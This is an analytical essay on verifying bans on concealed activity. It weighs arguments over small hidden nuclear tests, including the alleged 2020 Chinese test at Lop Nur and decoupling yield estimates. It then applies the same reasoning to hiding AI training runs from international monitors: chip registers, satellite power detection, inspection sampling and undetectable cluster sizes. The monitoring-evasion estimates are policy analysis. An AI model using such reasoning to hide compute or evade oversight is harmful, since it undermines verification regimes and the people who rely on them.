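Donald Barr, a retired Los Alamos radiochemist, answered that it is virtually impossible to disguise the debris. A nuclear explosion instantly creates a broad range of radioactive products that decay at known rates, and tampering with them would leave inconsistencies that analysts could spot. This is a good answer to the idea of framing another country, but it doesn't show that analysts could identify the country responsible, since they might have no earlier sample from it to compare.

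Bailey and Scheber thought this kind of test might already have happened. In 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion over the southern Indian Ocean. Experts at the weapons laboratories were convinced that the flash came from a test, but a presidential panel concluded that a small meteoroid had probably hit the satellite and reflected sunlight into its sensors. Two former officials, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, later claimed that Israel and South Africa had tested a bomb together. Three decades after the flash, experts still disagreed about whether it was a test.

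Garwin replied that a country with stolen secrets, as some people alleged of China, couldn't turn them into a deployable thermonuclear weapon without tests that the treaty forbids. This shows that the country would need a test, which would be hard to hide underground given the 2002 committee's point about size. The fourth premise doesn't apply to a single test at sea, where the only deterrent is the fear of being traced. Neither committee tried to estimate how likely all this is, because it depends on whether a nuclear power would hand over a design or lose one to a thief.

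### New weapons that threaten allies

Foster also warned about battlefield weapons. Russian sources had said that Russia was deploying low-yield "clean" weapons, which leave less radioactivity behind, while most American weapons were large and dirty. He wrote that in a crisis between Russia and an American ally, this difference could make people doubt America's promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. Allies such as South Korea, Japan and Turkey might then want nuclear weapons of their own. Bailey and Scheber added that Russia reportedly had about 3,800 operational non-strategic warheads and the United States fewer than 500.

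Scheber thought that the 2012 committee had hidden this problem behind the word "strategic". Its Finding 4-12 on Russia and China covered only new strategic weapons, and he told his audience to "note the qualifier". He objected to using the strategic balance as the measure of harm, though he did not dispute how much yield a strategic weapon needs. His objection has some merit, because the committee had conceded that low-yield weapons could threaten allies. The 2009 commissioners had also found that some allies wanted very specific American nuclear capabilities, and that some took poor readiness to test as a sign of weaker American commitment.

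The treaty's supporters replied that the United States already had many nuclear weapons of various yields. They quoted General James Cartwright, who then commanded American nuclear forces and said he had seen no threat that only a new low-yield weapon could deter. In 2005 his first priority was making conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones. But Cartwright was describing what the American military needed, whereas Scheber was talking about reassurance, which he said happens "in the mind of an ally". Scheber's evidence was thin. He cited a survey in which only 8.2 percent of Turks thought NATO's protection was sufficient and 54 percent wanted Turkey to have nuclear weapons if Iran did, but the survey didn't ask about Russian battlefield weapons or a test ban.

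A bigger weakness is that the weapons Scheber named didn't depend on hidden tests. He said himself that Russia and China already had test data on them, and Foster traced the clean weapons to Soviet devices from the 1960s and 1970s. Hidden tests might help Russia improve them, but a perfectly verified treaty wouldn't take them away. The obstacle to new American weapons that Foster described was mostly political. He complained that Congress had refused money for them, and that the Obama administration hadn't asked the laboratories whether they could provide them with or without testing. So the fifth premise, that other states could counter such gains without testing, is weakened but not refuted. The United States probably could respond, although Harold Brown, a former defence secretary who didn't support the treaty as written, warned that new low-yield American weapons would give other countries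 an excuse to seek their own.

### Regional rivals

Kathleen Bailey and Barker argued that a weapon of 1 or 2 kt can be militarily and politically significant "to any proliferator". With commercially available guidance, a country could drop such a weapon accurately on a major city or military base and do massive damage, so it would not need a large thermonuclear bomb to threaten its neighbours. The committees, by contrast, had judged a hidden advance partly by whether the United States would have to resume testing in response.

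Supporters reply that a newcomer can build a crude bomb of 10 to 20 kt without any test, so a hidden test adds little to the danger. Opponents themselves supply some of the best evidence for this reply. Robinson said that untested first-generation weapons could yield 15 to 50 kt. Bailey and Scheber, arguing that the treaty wouldn't stop proliferation, repeatedly wrote that countries don't need tests to build simple nuclear weapons. If that's true, a country that mainly wants to destroy a nearby city has little reason to develop a 1 kt bomb through secret tests.

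Small tests could still help a new nuclear state make its bomb lighter or more reliable. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than 1 kt, and some analysts called it a failure. Hecker thought the device could have been a smaller, more advanced design and that the North Koreans had probably learned a lot. But North Korea hadn't tried to muffle the explosion. More than 20 stations of the monitoring system recorded it, and the seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim could tell from the signal that it wasn't an earthquake.

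The reply therefore answers most of the factual claim, because hidden tests would only improve a weapon that a regional power could have anyway, but it doesn't address the standard of harm. It would be little comfort to South Korea or Japan that the United States didn't need to test in response to a lighter North Korean warhead. Relying on the reply also creates a problem for the treaty's supporters. Robinson noted that the 2012 committee had repeatedly said the United States could respond to a threat equally well "whether or not the CTBT were in force", and he asked whether its members were still advocates of the treaty.

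### Obeying while others gain

Robinson's main objection, which he had made to the Senate in 1999, was that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. He was thinking of an experiment to check whether the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon still worked. In 1995, when the Clinton administration was choosing a yield limit, the laboratories asked for one somewhat below 1 kt so that they could do this experiment. The government refused, on the advice of a panel that included some later members of the two academy committees. Robinson believed that other countries could now do such experiments without being caught.

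Bailey and Scheber thought Russia was already doing something similar at very low yields. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, and they said Russia read it less strictly than the United States did. They reported that the head of a Russian weapons laboratory told American hosts in 2003 that Russia was conducting hydronuclear experiments too small to detect. Soviet engineers had also built steel and fibreglass chambers, known as Kolba, that could contain an explosion equivalent to 150 to 200 kg of TNT. Bailey and Scheber admitted it was "speculative" whether Russia still set off explosions in such containers, and for what purpose.

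This objection challenges part of the fifth premise, the claim that the United States can do without small tests. Opponents feared losing expertise as well as data. In about 2010, Livermore's director said that 18 of its employees had relevant experience of underground testing and that all but one could retire. Bailey and Scheber also pointed to the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. When American testing resumed, the laboratories found serious problems in four warhead designs they had believed were sound.

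According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters replied that the American laboratory directors should be asked whether they would rather have the Russian or Chinese programme, including the option of very small tests, or their own, with its computers and advanced experiments but no tests. The directors later told the 2012 committee that they would rather spend money elsewhere than on tests of a few kilograms. But the laboratories' request in 1995 suggests that they would have liked tests of several hundred tons. A rival would probably need a cavity to hide explosions that large, so the advantage is less certain than Robinson implied.

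The United States has held to zero yield since 1992 without ratifying the test ban treaty, so the asymmetry Robinson feared already existed. Ratification would add a legal barrier to ending it. Bailey and Scheber's foreword compared this to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left only after years of argument and, in the foreword's view, the shock of the September 11 attacks. Supporters of ratification pointed to the president's right to withdraw. Much of the disagreement is factual, mainly about whether American warheads will stay reliable without tests. By 2008 the laboratories had supported 12 annual assessments that the warheads were safe and reliable, but Foster blamed underfunding for an ageing stockpile and too few warhead inspections. Someone who accepted the assessments could still object on principle to an unequal bargain, which the significance argument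 doesn't address.

### Violations that nobody can prove

A person could accept all five premises and still think that a ban loses its value when countries break it without consequences. Bailey argues in *The CTBT Remains Fatally Flawed* (2016) that the treaty "would hobble only those that comply". She and Scheber had earlier compared it with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In 2005 the State Department had concerns about whether China, Iran, Russia and Sudan were obeying the chemical convention, yet no country had used its right to demand a challenge inspection, partly because a search that found nothing would clear the suspect. James Baker's demand that verification also catch marginal violations reflects a similar worry.

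Robinson thought the lack of a definition made the problem worse. In 2009 he asked how a government could formally accuse another of breaking the treaty, or convince other countries of the violation, when nobody had agreed on what counted as one.

Supporters answered that the treaty's extra monitoring would make cheaters easier to catch. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, conceded that nobody could be certain of detecting very small tests, but argued that the higher chance of detection would deter more of them. Supporters also disagreed with opponents about the purpose of the norm against testing. In December 2007 the UN General Assembly voted 176 to 1 to urge the treaty's early entry into force, with only the United States against, and many of the governments in favour valued the ban as a step towards disarmament.

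Albright's reply holds for tests of tens of tons but not for tests of a few kilograms, which remote monitors would miss with or without the treaty. A test that small can't weaken the norm by example if nobody suspects it. The damage comes when one government believes that another is cheating and can't show it. Rejecting the treaty doesn't solve this problem, because the moratorium has it too and provides for no inspections. Such suspicion existed by 2009, when the commissioners who opposed ratification wrote that Russia had apparently carried out nuclear tests, and the treaty's supporters had no way to prove them wrong.

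## Allegations of low-yield tests by Russia and China, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the US government began to make such accusations publicly. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests in violation of its moratorium, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. In June the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the IMS, published a reply from its senior advisers, who wrote that all signatories understood the treaty to ban explosions of any yield (CTBTO, 2019). That August the State Department reported that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. The department did not say that China had violated the treaty, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

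Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, doubts that every signatory reads the treaty the same way. He told Michigan Public (2026) that China and Russia may both think it permits small chain reactions.

If the Russian tests were hydronuclear, they do not undermine the significance argument, because the 2012 committee had already allowed for that possibility and seen no significant advantage in such tests. But "low-yield" can also mean hundreds of tons, and without a stated yield, outsiders couldn't tell whether the alleged tests were militarily significant.

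### The event of 22 June 2020

The accusation against China was more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and had been preparing tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented evidence from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The station, about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami working group in California, puts the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between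 1990 and 1996 at magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Even the weakest of them produced a seismic signal about 140 times stronger than the event Yeaw described.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February he added that the system had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that the CTBTO could not determine their cause from those data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

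NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the pressure waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it cautioned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The locations don't help much either. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the positions Floyd gave are more than 100 km from the test site. They are also about 59 km apart. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. If so, both signals came from the same place, and at least one position is wrong by about 30 km or more. Errors that large are quite possible with so little data, but they mean the data can't tie the event to the test site.

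In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) searched the IMS records for events that routine analysis had missed, looking for signals that resembled those of 76 earlier events in the region. His program found 30 candidates over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places with known earthquakes or industry and at times that suggested mining. This is weak evidence against a test because, with stations at regional distances, the method finds only events within several kilometres of an earlier one and could easily miss an explosion in a new place.

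Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the site or without leaving visible signs. The United States hasn't announced any detection of radioactive debris. American officials may have better evidence that they can't publish. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks they probably have high confidence in their evidence, since members of Congress with access to the intelligence haven't disputed it.

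### How large it could have been

Suppose that the event was a nuclear test. The National Research Council's formula for regions where seismic waves travel well, which include large parts of China, gives the fully coupled yield:

2.75 = 4.45 + log10(yield in kt), so the yield is 10^−1.70 ≈ 0.02 kt, or 20 tons.

With a constant of 4.05, which applies to regions of poorer propagation, the exponent is −1.30 and the yield is 50 tons. If China tested in a cavity in hard rock and achieved the committee's decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the actual yield was 0.4 to 0.8 kt by the first formula and 1 to 2 kt by the second.

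Other estimates are lower. The State Department put the coupled yield at about 10 tons, according to Rombach, and NORSAR put it at 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi. The choice of formula may explain part of the difference. The formula with a shallower slope of 0.75, which the 2012 committee rejected for small tests, gives about 5 tons for the same magnitude.

Muffling also depends on the cavity's shape. The factor of 20 to 40 is for a chamber built to muffle the explosion well, but Kitov reports a factor of only about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. The table applies both ranges to each estimate.

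| Basis of the estimate | Fully coupled yield | Yield in a tunnel-like cavity (factor 5–10) | Yield in a good hard-rock cavity (factor 20–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORSAR | 3–15 tons | 15–150 tons | 60–600 tons |
| State Department | 10 tons | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons |
| First formula (constant 4.45) | 20 tons | 100–200 tons | 0.4–0.8 kt |
| Second formula (constant 4.05) | 50 tons | 250–500 tons | 1–2 kt |

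The yield estimates for this one signal range from 15 tons to 2 kt, a factor of more than 100. Part of this uncertainty comes from the magnitude, which is based on one station's reading. It also isn't clear that Yeaw's 2.75 is on the scale the committee's formulas use. An error of 0.3 in magnitude would change every yield in the table by a factor of two.

The decoupling factor is just as uncertain, because nobody is known to have decoupled a nuclear test in hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies on a salt lake. The decoupling factor for salt, 70, would raise the estimated yield to 1.4 or 3.5 kt, depending on the formula. But Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, and a salt lake at the surface doesn't imply a thick layer of salt at the right depth.

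If the cavity collapsed 12 seconds after the explosion, as Rombach suggests, the explosion had probably cracked its walls. The muffling may therefore have been incomplete, and the yield lower than the right-hand column shows. So the double signal makes a test look more likely, but it is also a reason to doubt the largest yields.

Fully muffling a test would also have required digging a large cavity. A 1 kt test needs a spherical cavity with a radius of 25 metres. Scaling the volume in proportion to yield gives about 26,000 cubic metres for 0.4 kt and 130,000 for 2 kt. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that satellite images show at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur in recent years, along with more equipment and housing. That makes such digging plausible, but the United States and Russia have also expanded their test sites.

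### What China could have learned

Most of the estimates fall in the 2012 committee's range of 100 tons to 1 kt, in which an experienced country could test a complete compact weapon. Only the second formula with a good cavity gives 1 to 2 kt, the range where the committee's table first lists low-yield boosted weapons. A test at the lowest estimates, below 100 tons, would still allow work on very small weapons.

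All of these yields are far below those of the "several multi-kiloton tests" that the committee thought China would need for a new type of strategic weapon. The committee's main finding about China would therefore still hold even if the allegation is true and the yield was near the top of the estimates. If true, the allegation would refute the claim that nobody would bother to cheat at such yields. Yeaw argued that states don't take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain".

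The alleged test may have been a safety test, but Rombach thinks that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for one. Such yields can happen by accident, as in 1957, when an American safety test, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada test site. Rombach finds it more plausible that China was testing a warhead design, perhaps for a battlefield weapon of less than 1 kt that it could use in a war over Taiwan. Such a weapon wouldn't alter the balance between Chinese and American long-range forces, but Foster and Scheber had complained that the committees played down this kind of threat to allies.

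China also fits poorly into the committee's two groups of countries. It has had thermonuclear weapons for decades, but it carried out only 45 tests, with what Rombach calls comparatively rudimentary instruments. Modern instruments and computers might let it learn more from a 400-ton test than it could have in the 1990s, and the results would help it check its computer models. The 2012 table omits this benefit because it lists the weapons a country could develop, not how much a test improves its calculations.

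The 2002 committee was reassured that China had only about 20 intercontinental missiles. By 2026 China had about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,000 by 2030, according to NPR. Small tests won't produce a new full-size warhead, but partial improvements are more useful to a country building hundreds of warheads. The yield needed for a significant advance hasn't necessarily fallen, but the committee's judgement that China had little use for partial advances now looks out of date.

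### Detected, but not proved

The signal's magnitude of 2.75 was about what a careful cheater would aim for, because it was below 3.0, the committee's evasion threshold for distant stations. On the normal curve used earlier, the main IMS network would have had less than a 1 percent chance of recording the signal at the three stations needed for a detection. The dense network of regional stations that the committee imagined would have had about an 85 percent chance. One station recorded the signal, which was enough to arouse suspicion but not to settle the matter.

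Floyd first described 500 tons as the yield that the IMS can detect. On 17 February he described it as the yield at which the IMS can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. The second description fits better with the committee's detection threshold of 90 tons, since identification needs a stronger signal than detection.

The difference matters to the significance argument because a cheater who only has to avoid identification could in principle set off a 10 to 20 kt explosion in a good hard-rock cavity and produce a signal equivalent to 500 tons. That yield is enough to develop boosted weapons and some thermonuclear ones. In practice the cheater would need a cavity more than 50 metres in radius, and many stations would record an event of about magnitude 4.2, which intelligence agencies would investigate by other means. But the argument depends on detection leading to a judgement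 about what the event was, and in 2020 it led to no public judgement.

The accusation also came more than five and a half years after the event. If China tested a new warhead in 2020, it has had ample time to build the warhead, which Nitze's standard is meant to prevent. The delay doesn't prove that verification failed. American agencies may have known much earlier, and Nitze's standard doesn't require a prompt response to a test that wasn't militarily significant.

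Osugi explains that if the treaty had been in force, the United States could have demanded clarification from China or asked for an on-site inspection. But an inspection team would have needed a better location than the two positions Floyd gave, and would have had to arrive while there was still evidence to find. Governments could also give notice of chemical explosions above 300 tons, which might prevent some false alarms.

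### Why the yield made little political difference

On 30 October 2025, before the American government made the accusation, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, and does so in many ways that don't involve a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others missile tests. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary didn't make clear which he meant.

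Trump's reason was that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were already testing, as the Russian daily MK recalled in *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026). He didn't argue that any of them had gained a militarily significant advantage. His complaint, like Robinson's earlier one, was about unequal rules, so by his reasoning a 2 kg test would justify an American response as much as a 2 kt test would.

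DiNanno's speech connected the alleged Chinese tests to Trump's announcement, which he mentioned immediately before describing them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired the day before. The administration wanted China in any successor treaty, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*, and Rombach thinks the timing was no coincidence. In Trump's first term, officials had discussed using an American test to push China into such talks. So the allegation served a diplomatic purpose that didn't require a yield estimate, and Yeaw declined to give one when he presented the evidence.

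Yield also matters little in American law. Rombach describes a clause in the moratorium that allows the United States to test again if another state does, and thinks the allegations might provide a legal justification for doing so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested openly since 1996 without the United States using the clause, so using it is a political choice.

Russia reacted to the October announcement rather than to evidence about China. Its defence minister, Andrey Belousov, proposed preparing for tests and said that Russia could carry them out at Novaya Zemlya at short notice. If the United States and Russia both resumed testing, the military consequences would come from their open tests, which would not need to have small yields. An undetectable test could in this way greatly change the strategic balance even if the cheater learned nothing from it. The 2002 committee had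 expected such indirect effects only if other governments detected or suspected a secret test, and in 2026 suspicion was enough to cause them.

Supporters of the treaty didn't base their argument on small yields either. Floyd said that any nuclear test explosion by any state was "of deepest concern". In May 2026 a group of non-governmental organisations said in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) that universal compliance with zero yield was essential to global peace and security. These statements are consistent with the significance argument, which concerns military effects and not the norm against testing. But someone who says that every violation threatens global security will find it hard to convince a sceptical senator that the undetectable ones don't matter.

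The better argument from opponents of renewed American testing was that the United States has carried out more than 20 times as many tests as China, so Chinese scientists would probably learn far more from each new one. Rombach and both CSIS analysts concluded that a return to testing would help America's rivals more than the United States. The same reasoning implies that China's hidden tests are worth more to it than an American laboratory would guess from its own experience. Bailey and Scheber had said roughly the same about Russia.

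Rodgers and Bermudez proposed a compromise in case the administration insisted on testing. The nuclear powers could allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. This resembles the American proposal of 1960, which would have legalised tests too small to police. The compromise would remove the asymmetry that Robinson complained about, but tests just under 500 tons could include full trials of small battlefield weapons. Governments would also have to distinguish a legal 400-ton test from an illegal one of several kilotons in a cavity, and the dispute over 2020 is about that kind of distinction.

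### The Nevada experiment and the debate since

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) said that the experiment was meant especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions, and that the United States had "determined" that China conducted one in 2020. Its scientists recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the air for tracers added to the explosives. They planned to use the data to check their models and refine the algorithms that identify nuclear explosions.

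This work could strengthen the first premise of the significance argument by lowering the yield that a cheater can hide. The tracers may matter most, because they could show how gas escapes from underground, and leaking gas is one of the few signs that an explosion was nuclear. But the experiment can't remove the main doubt about the yield in 2020, because another chemical explosion doesn't show how a nuclear device of several hundred tons would behave in a hard-rock cavity.

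The American debate about resuming explosive tests was still open in November 2026. On 15 November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. He repeated that Russia would respond in proportion if the United States or another power tested.

Three days later Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued for American tests on different grounds, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026). He said models of how a nuclear explosion damages electronics date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger, so nobody knows which modern equipment would survive. He imagined China setting off a weapon in space that disabled South Korea's defences just before a North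 Korean invasion.

Luckey's argument challenges the fifth premise, that the United States can counter new threats without resuming tests. If he is right, the United States has a reason to test even if every other country keeps to zero yield. A hidden 400-ton explosion at Lop Nur would not support his argument, which has nothing to do with secret testing.

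## How large an AI training run could be hidden: estimates since 2023

The first premise of the significance argument is that monitors would probably detect a violation above some size. A training run sends out no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test. From outside, a data centre (a building full of networked computers) looks much the same whether its chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Even at a known site, the hardware doesn't show what a model is for, because training one for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, as Shavit observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Monitors therefore have to look for the hardware and then find out what it is being used for.

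### What would give a run away

The compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Chip purchases, power draw, buildings and staff grow with the number of chips, but not with the length of the run. A cluster (a group of networked chips) that trains for a year can perform as many operations as one four times its size that trains for three months, while drawing a quarter of the power. Monitors can therefore at best estimate the largest cluster they might miss. The largest run that could be hidden also depends on how long the cheater is willing to wait, though a longer project gives people more time to leak it.

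Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, base their scheme on counting chips. They think this would be less intrusive than accounting for electricity, which has many other uses, or for algorithms, which take up almost no space. Chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the essential printing machines. Governments could register each new chip as it leaves the factory.

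The chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of the total. It used public information and looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records and the power to compel answers should do better.

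Electricity use reveals the largest clusters. The H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing clusters. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 MW, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one.

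Satellites can pick out data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works reliably above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Seismologists have a similar problem with small explosions.

People are the remaining source of evidence. A government can protect whistleblowers, let foreign inspectors interview its engineers, or spy on its rivals. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A small project needs fewer people, so this evidence also weakens as the cluster shrinks.

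### Secret runs on declared chips

A cheater could keep an undeclared cluster or use a declared data centre for an unreported run. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheater would choose whichever violation is harder to detect. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the chance at the regime's weakest point.

For declared chips, Shavit proposed a system modelled partly on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The developer would record the data and settings it used, and would have to show that training with them could have produced the snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that nobody had tampered with them or left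 out their snapshots.

Shavit calculated the size of the sample needed to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a violation. Take a run of about 10^25 FLOP that finishes in 30 days. At full speed it needs about 3,800 H100s. If the company owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8 percent chance of having taken part. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one. The chance that a random chip holds evidence is therefore about 3.6 percent:

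0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 0.036

An inspector who checks 63 chips has about a 10 percent chance (0.964^63) of missing the run. That comes to about 770 inspections a year for this one company.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of that size anywhere in the world, assuming the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Smaller runs require more inspections, and by the same reasoning a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double both numbers of inspectors if the chips were as fast as he expected.

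Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation. It also aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end. By then the model exists and its owner can copy it without leaving a trace, so detection may come too late to meet Nitze's standard of effective verification. Shavit proposes setting the trigger at a fraction of the limit and inspecting continuously, which requires more inspections.

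Shavit also chose the 90 percent figure as a target, and it holds only if inspectors have a complete list of chips. He acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. His system could miss any training run small enough to use only the chips that governments hadn't found.

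Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation can miss small violations. Even if monitors could account for 99 percent of the work done by 100,000 H100s over three months, the remaining 1 percent would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, or "layers". One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips from outside, one recording the data passing between chips and the other recording physical measurements such as power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The personnel-based layers could start fairly soon, but the technical ones need considerable research before they can withstand a determined government. *Verification for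 International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks.

### The limits that researchers have proposed

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

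- The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty could use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Some well-known models already exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expect models below it not to be dangerous with current methods, and because they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress. Their choice wasn't based on monitors being able to detect every run above it.

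The cluster limit is meant to slow violations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to be legal and unmonitored, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

They judge that undeclared data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 are probably also relatively easy. They say it is unclear how hard it would be to find a cluster of 1,000, and that below 100 it may become quite difficult. They suggest that governments could start with the largest sites and work down, and they compare this to the 1963 test ban's exemption for underground tests.

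### A thousand chips for three months

Suppose that a government secretly runs 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption for training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The cluster would draw about 1.3 MW. The table does the same sum for other sizes and adds the judgements of Scher and colleagues.

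| H100s | Power | Training compute in 90 days | Could governments find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Starts to become difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Easily |

The thousand-chip run is three times the proposed limit and about the size of DeepSeek-V3, but much smaller than the training runs of leading models in recent years. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The same thousand chips would need about 19 months to match GPT-4 and 40 years to match Grok 4.

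To match Grok 4's training run in 90 days, a cheater would need about 160,000 H100s and 210 MW, as much power as a small city uses. Nobody in this literature thinks that would escape notice. But a run the size of GPT-4's would take about 6,400 H100s for 90 days and draw about 8 MW, slightly below the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

The first premise therefore holds for AI, but only well above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A run at that limit, 10^24 FLOP, needs about 320 H100s for 90 days, and the hardware would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. Satellites and power records would probably not reveal a run anywhere near that small, so enforcing the limit would depend on chip registers, informants and intelligence. Supporters of a zero-yield nuclear test ban faced a similar problem, because very small tests could also escape detection.

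These figures probably understate what a given cluster can do. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at half their top speed, which gives two and a half times as much training compute. A thousand H100s would then reach about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt, so if 10,000 H100s draw enough power to be detected, a cluster of newer chips drawing the same power would have fewer chips but do at least as much work.

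### How likely monitors are to find a hidden cluster

The National Research Council put the detection threshold for nuclear tests at only about two and a half times the evasion threshold. The estimates for hidden AI clusters are much vaguer. Scher and colleagues use words such as "easy" and "unclear" instead of probabilities. If the detection threshold is taken to be 10,000 chips, where they use "probably", and the evasion threshold 100 chips, below which they use "difficult", the two differ by a factor of 100.

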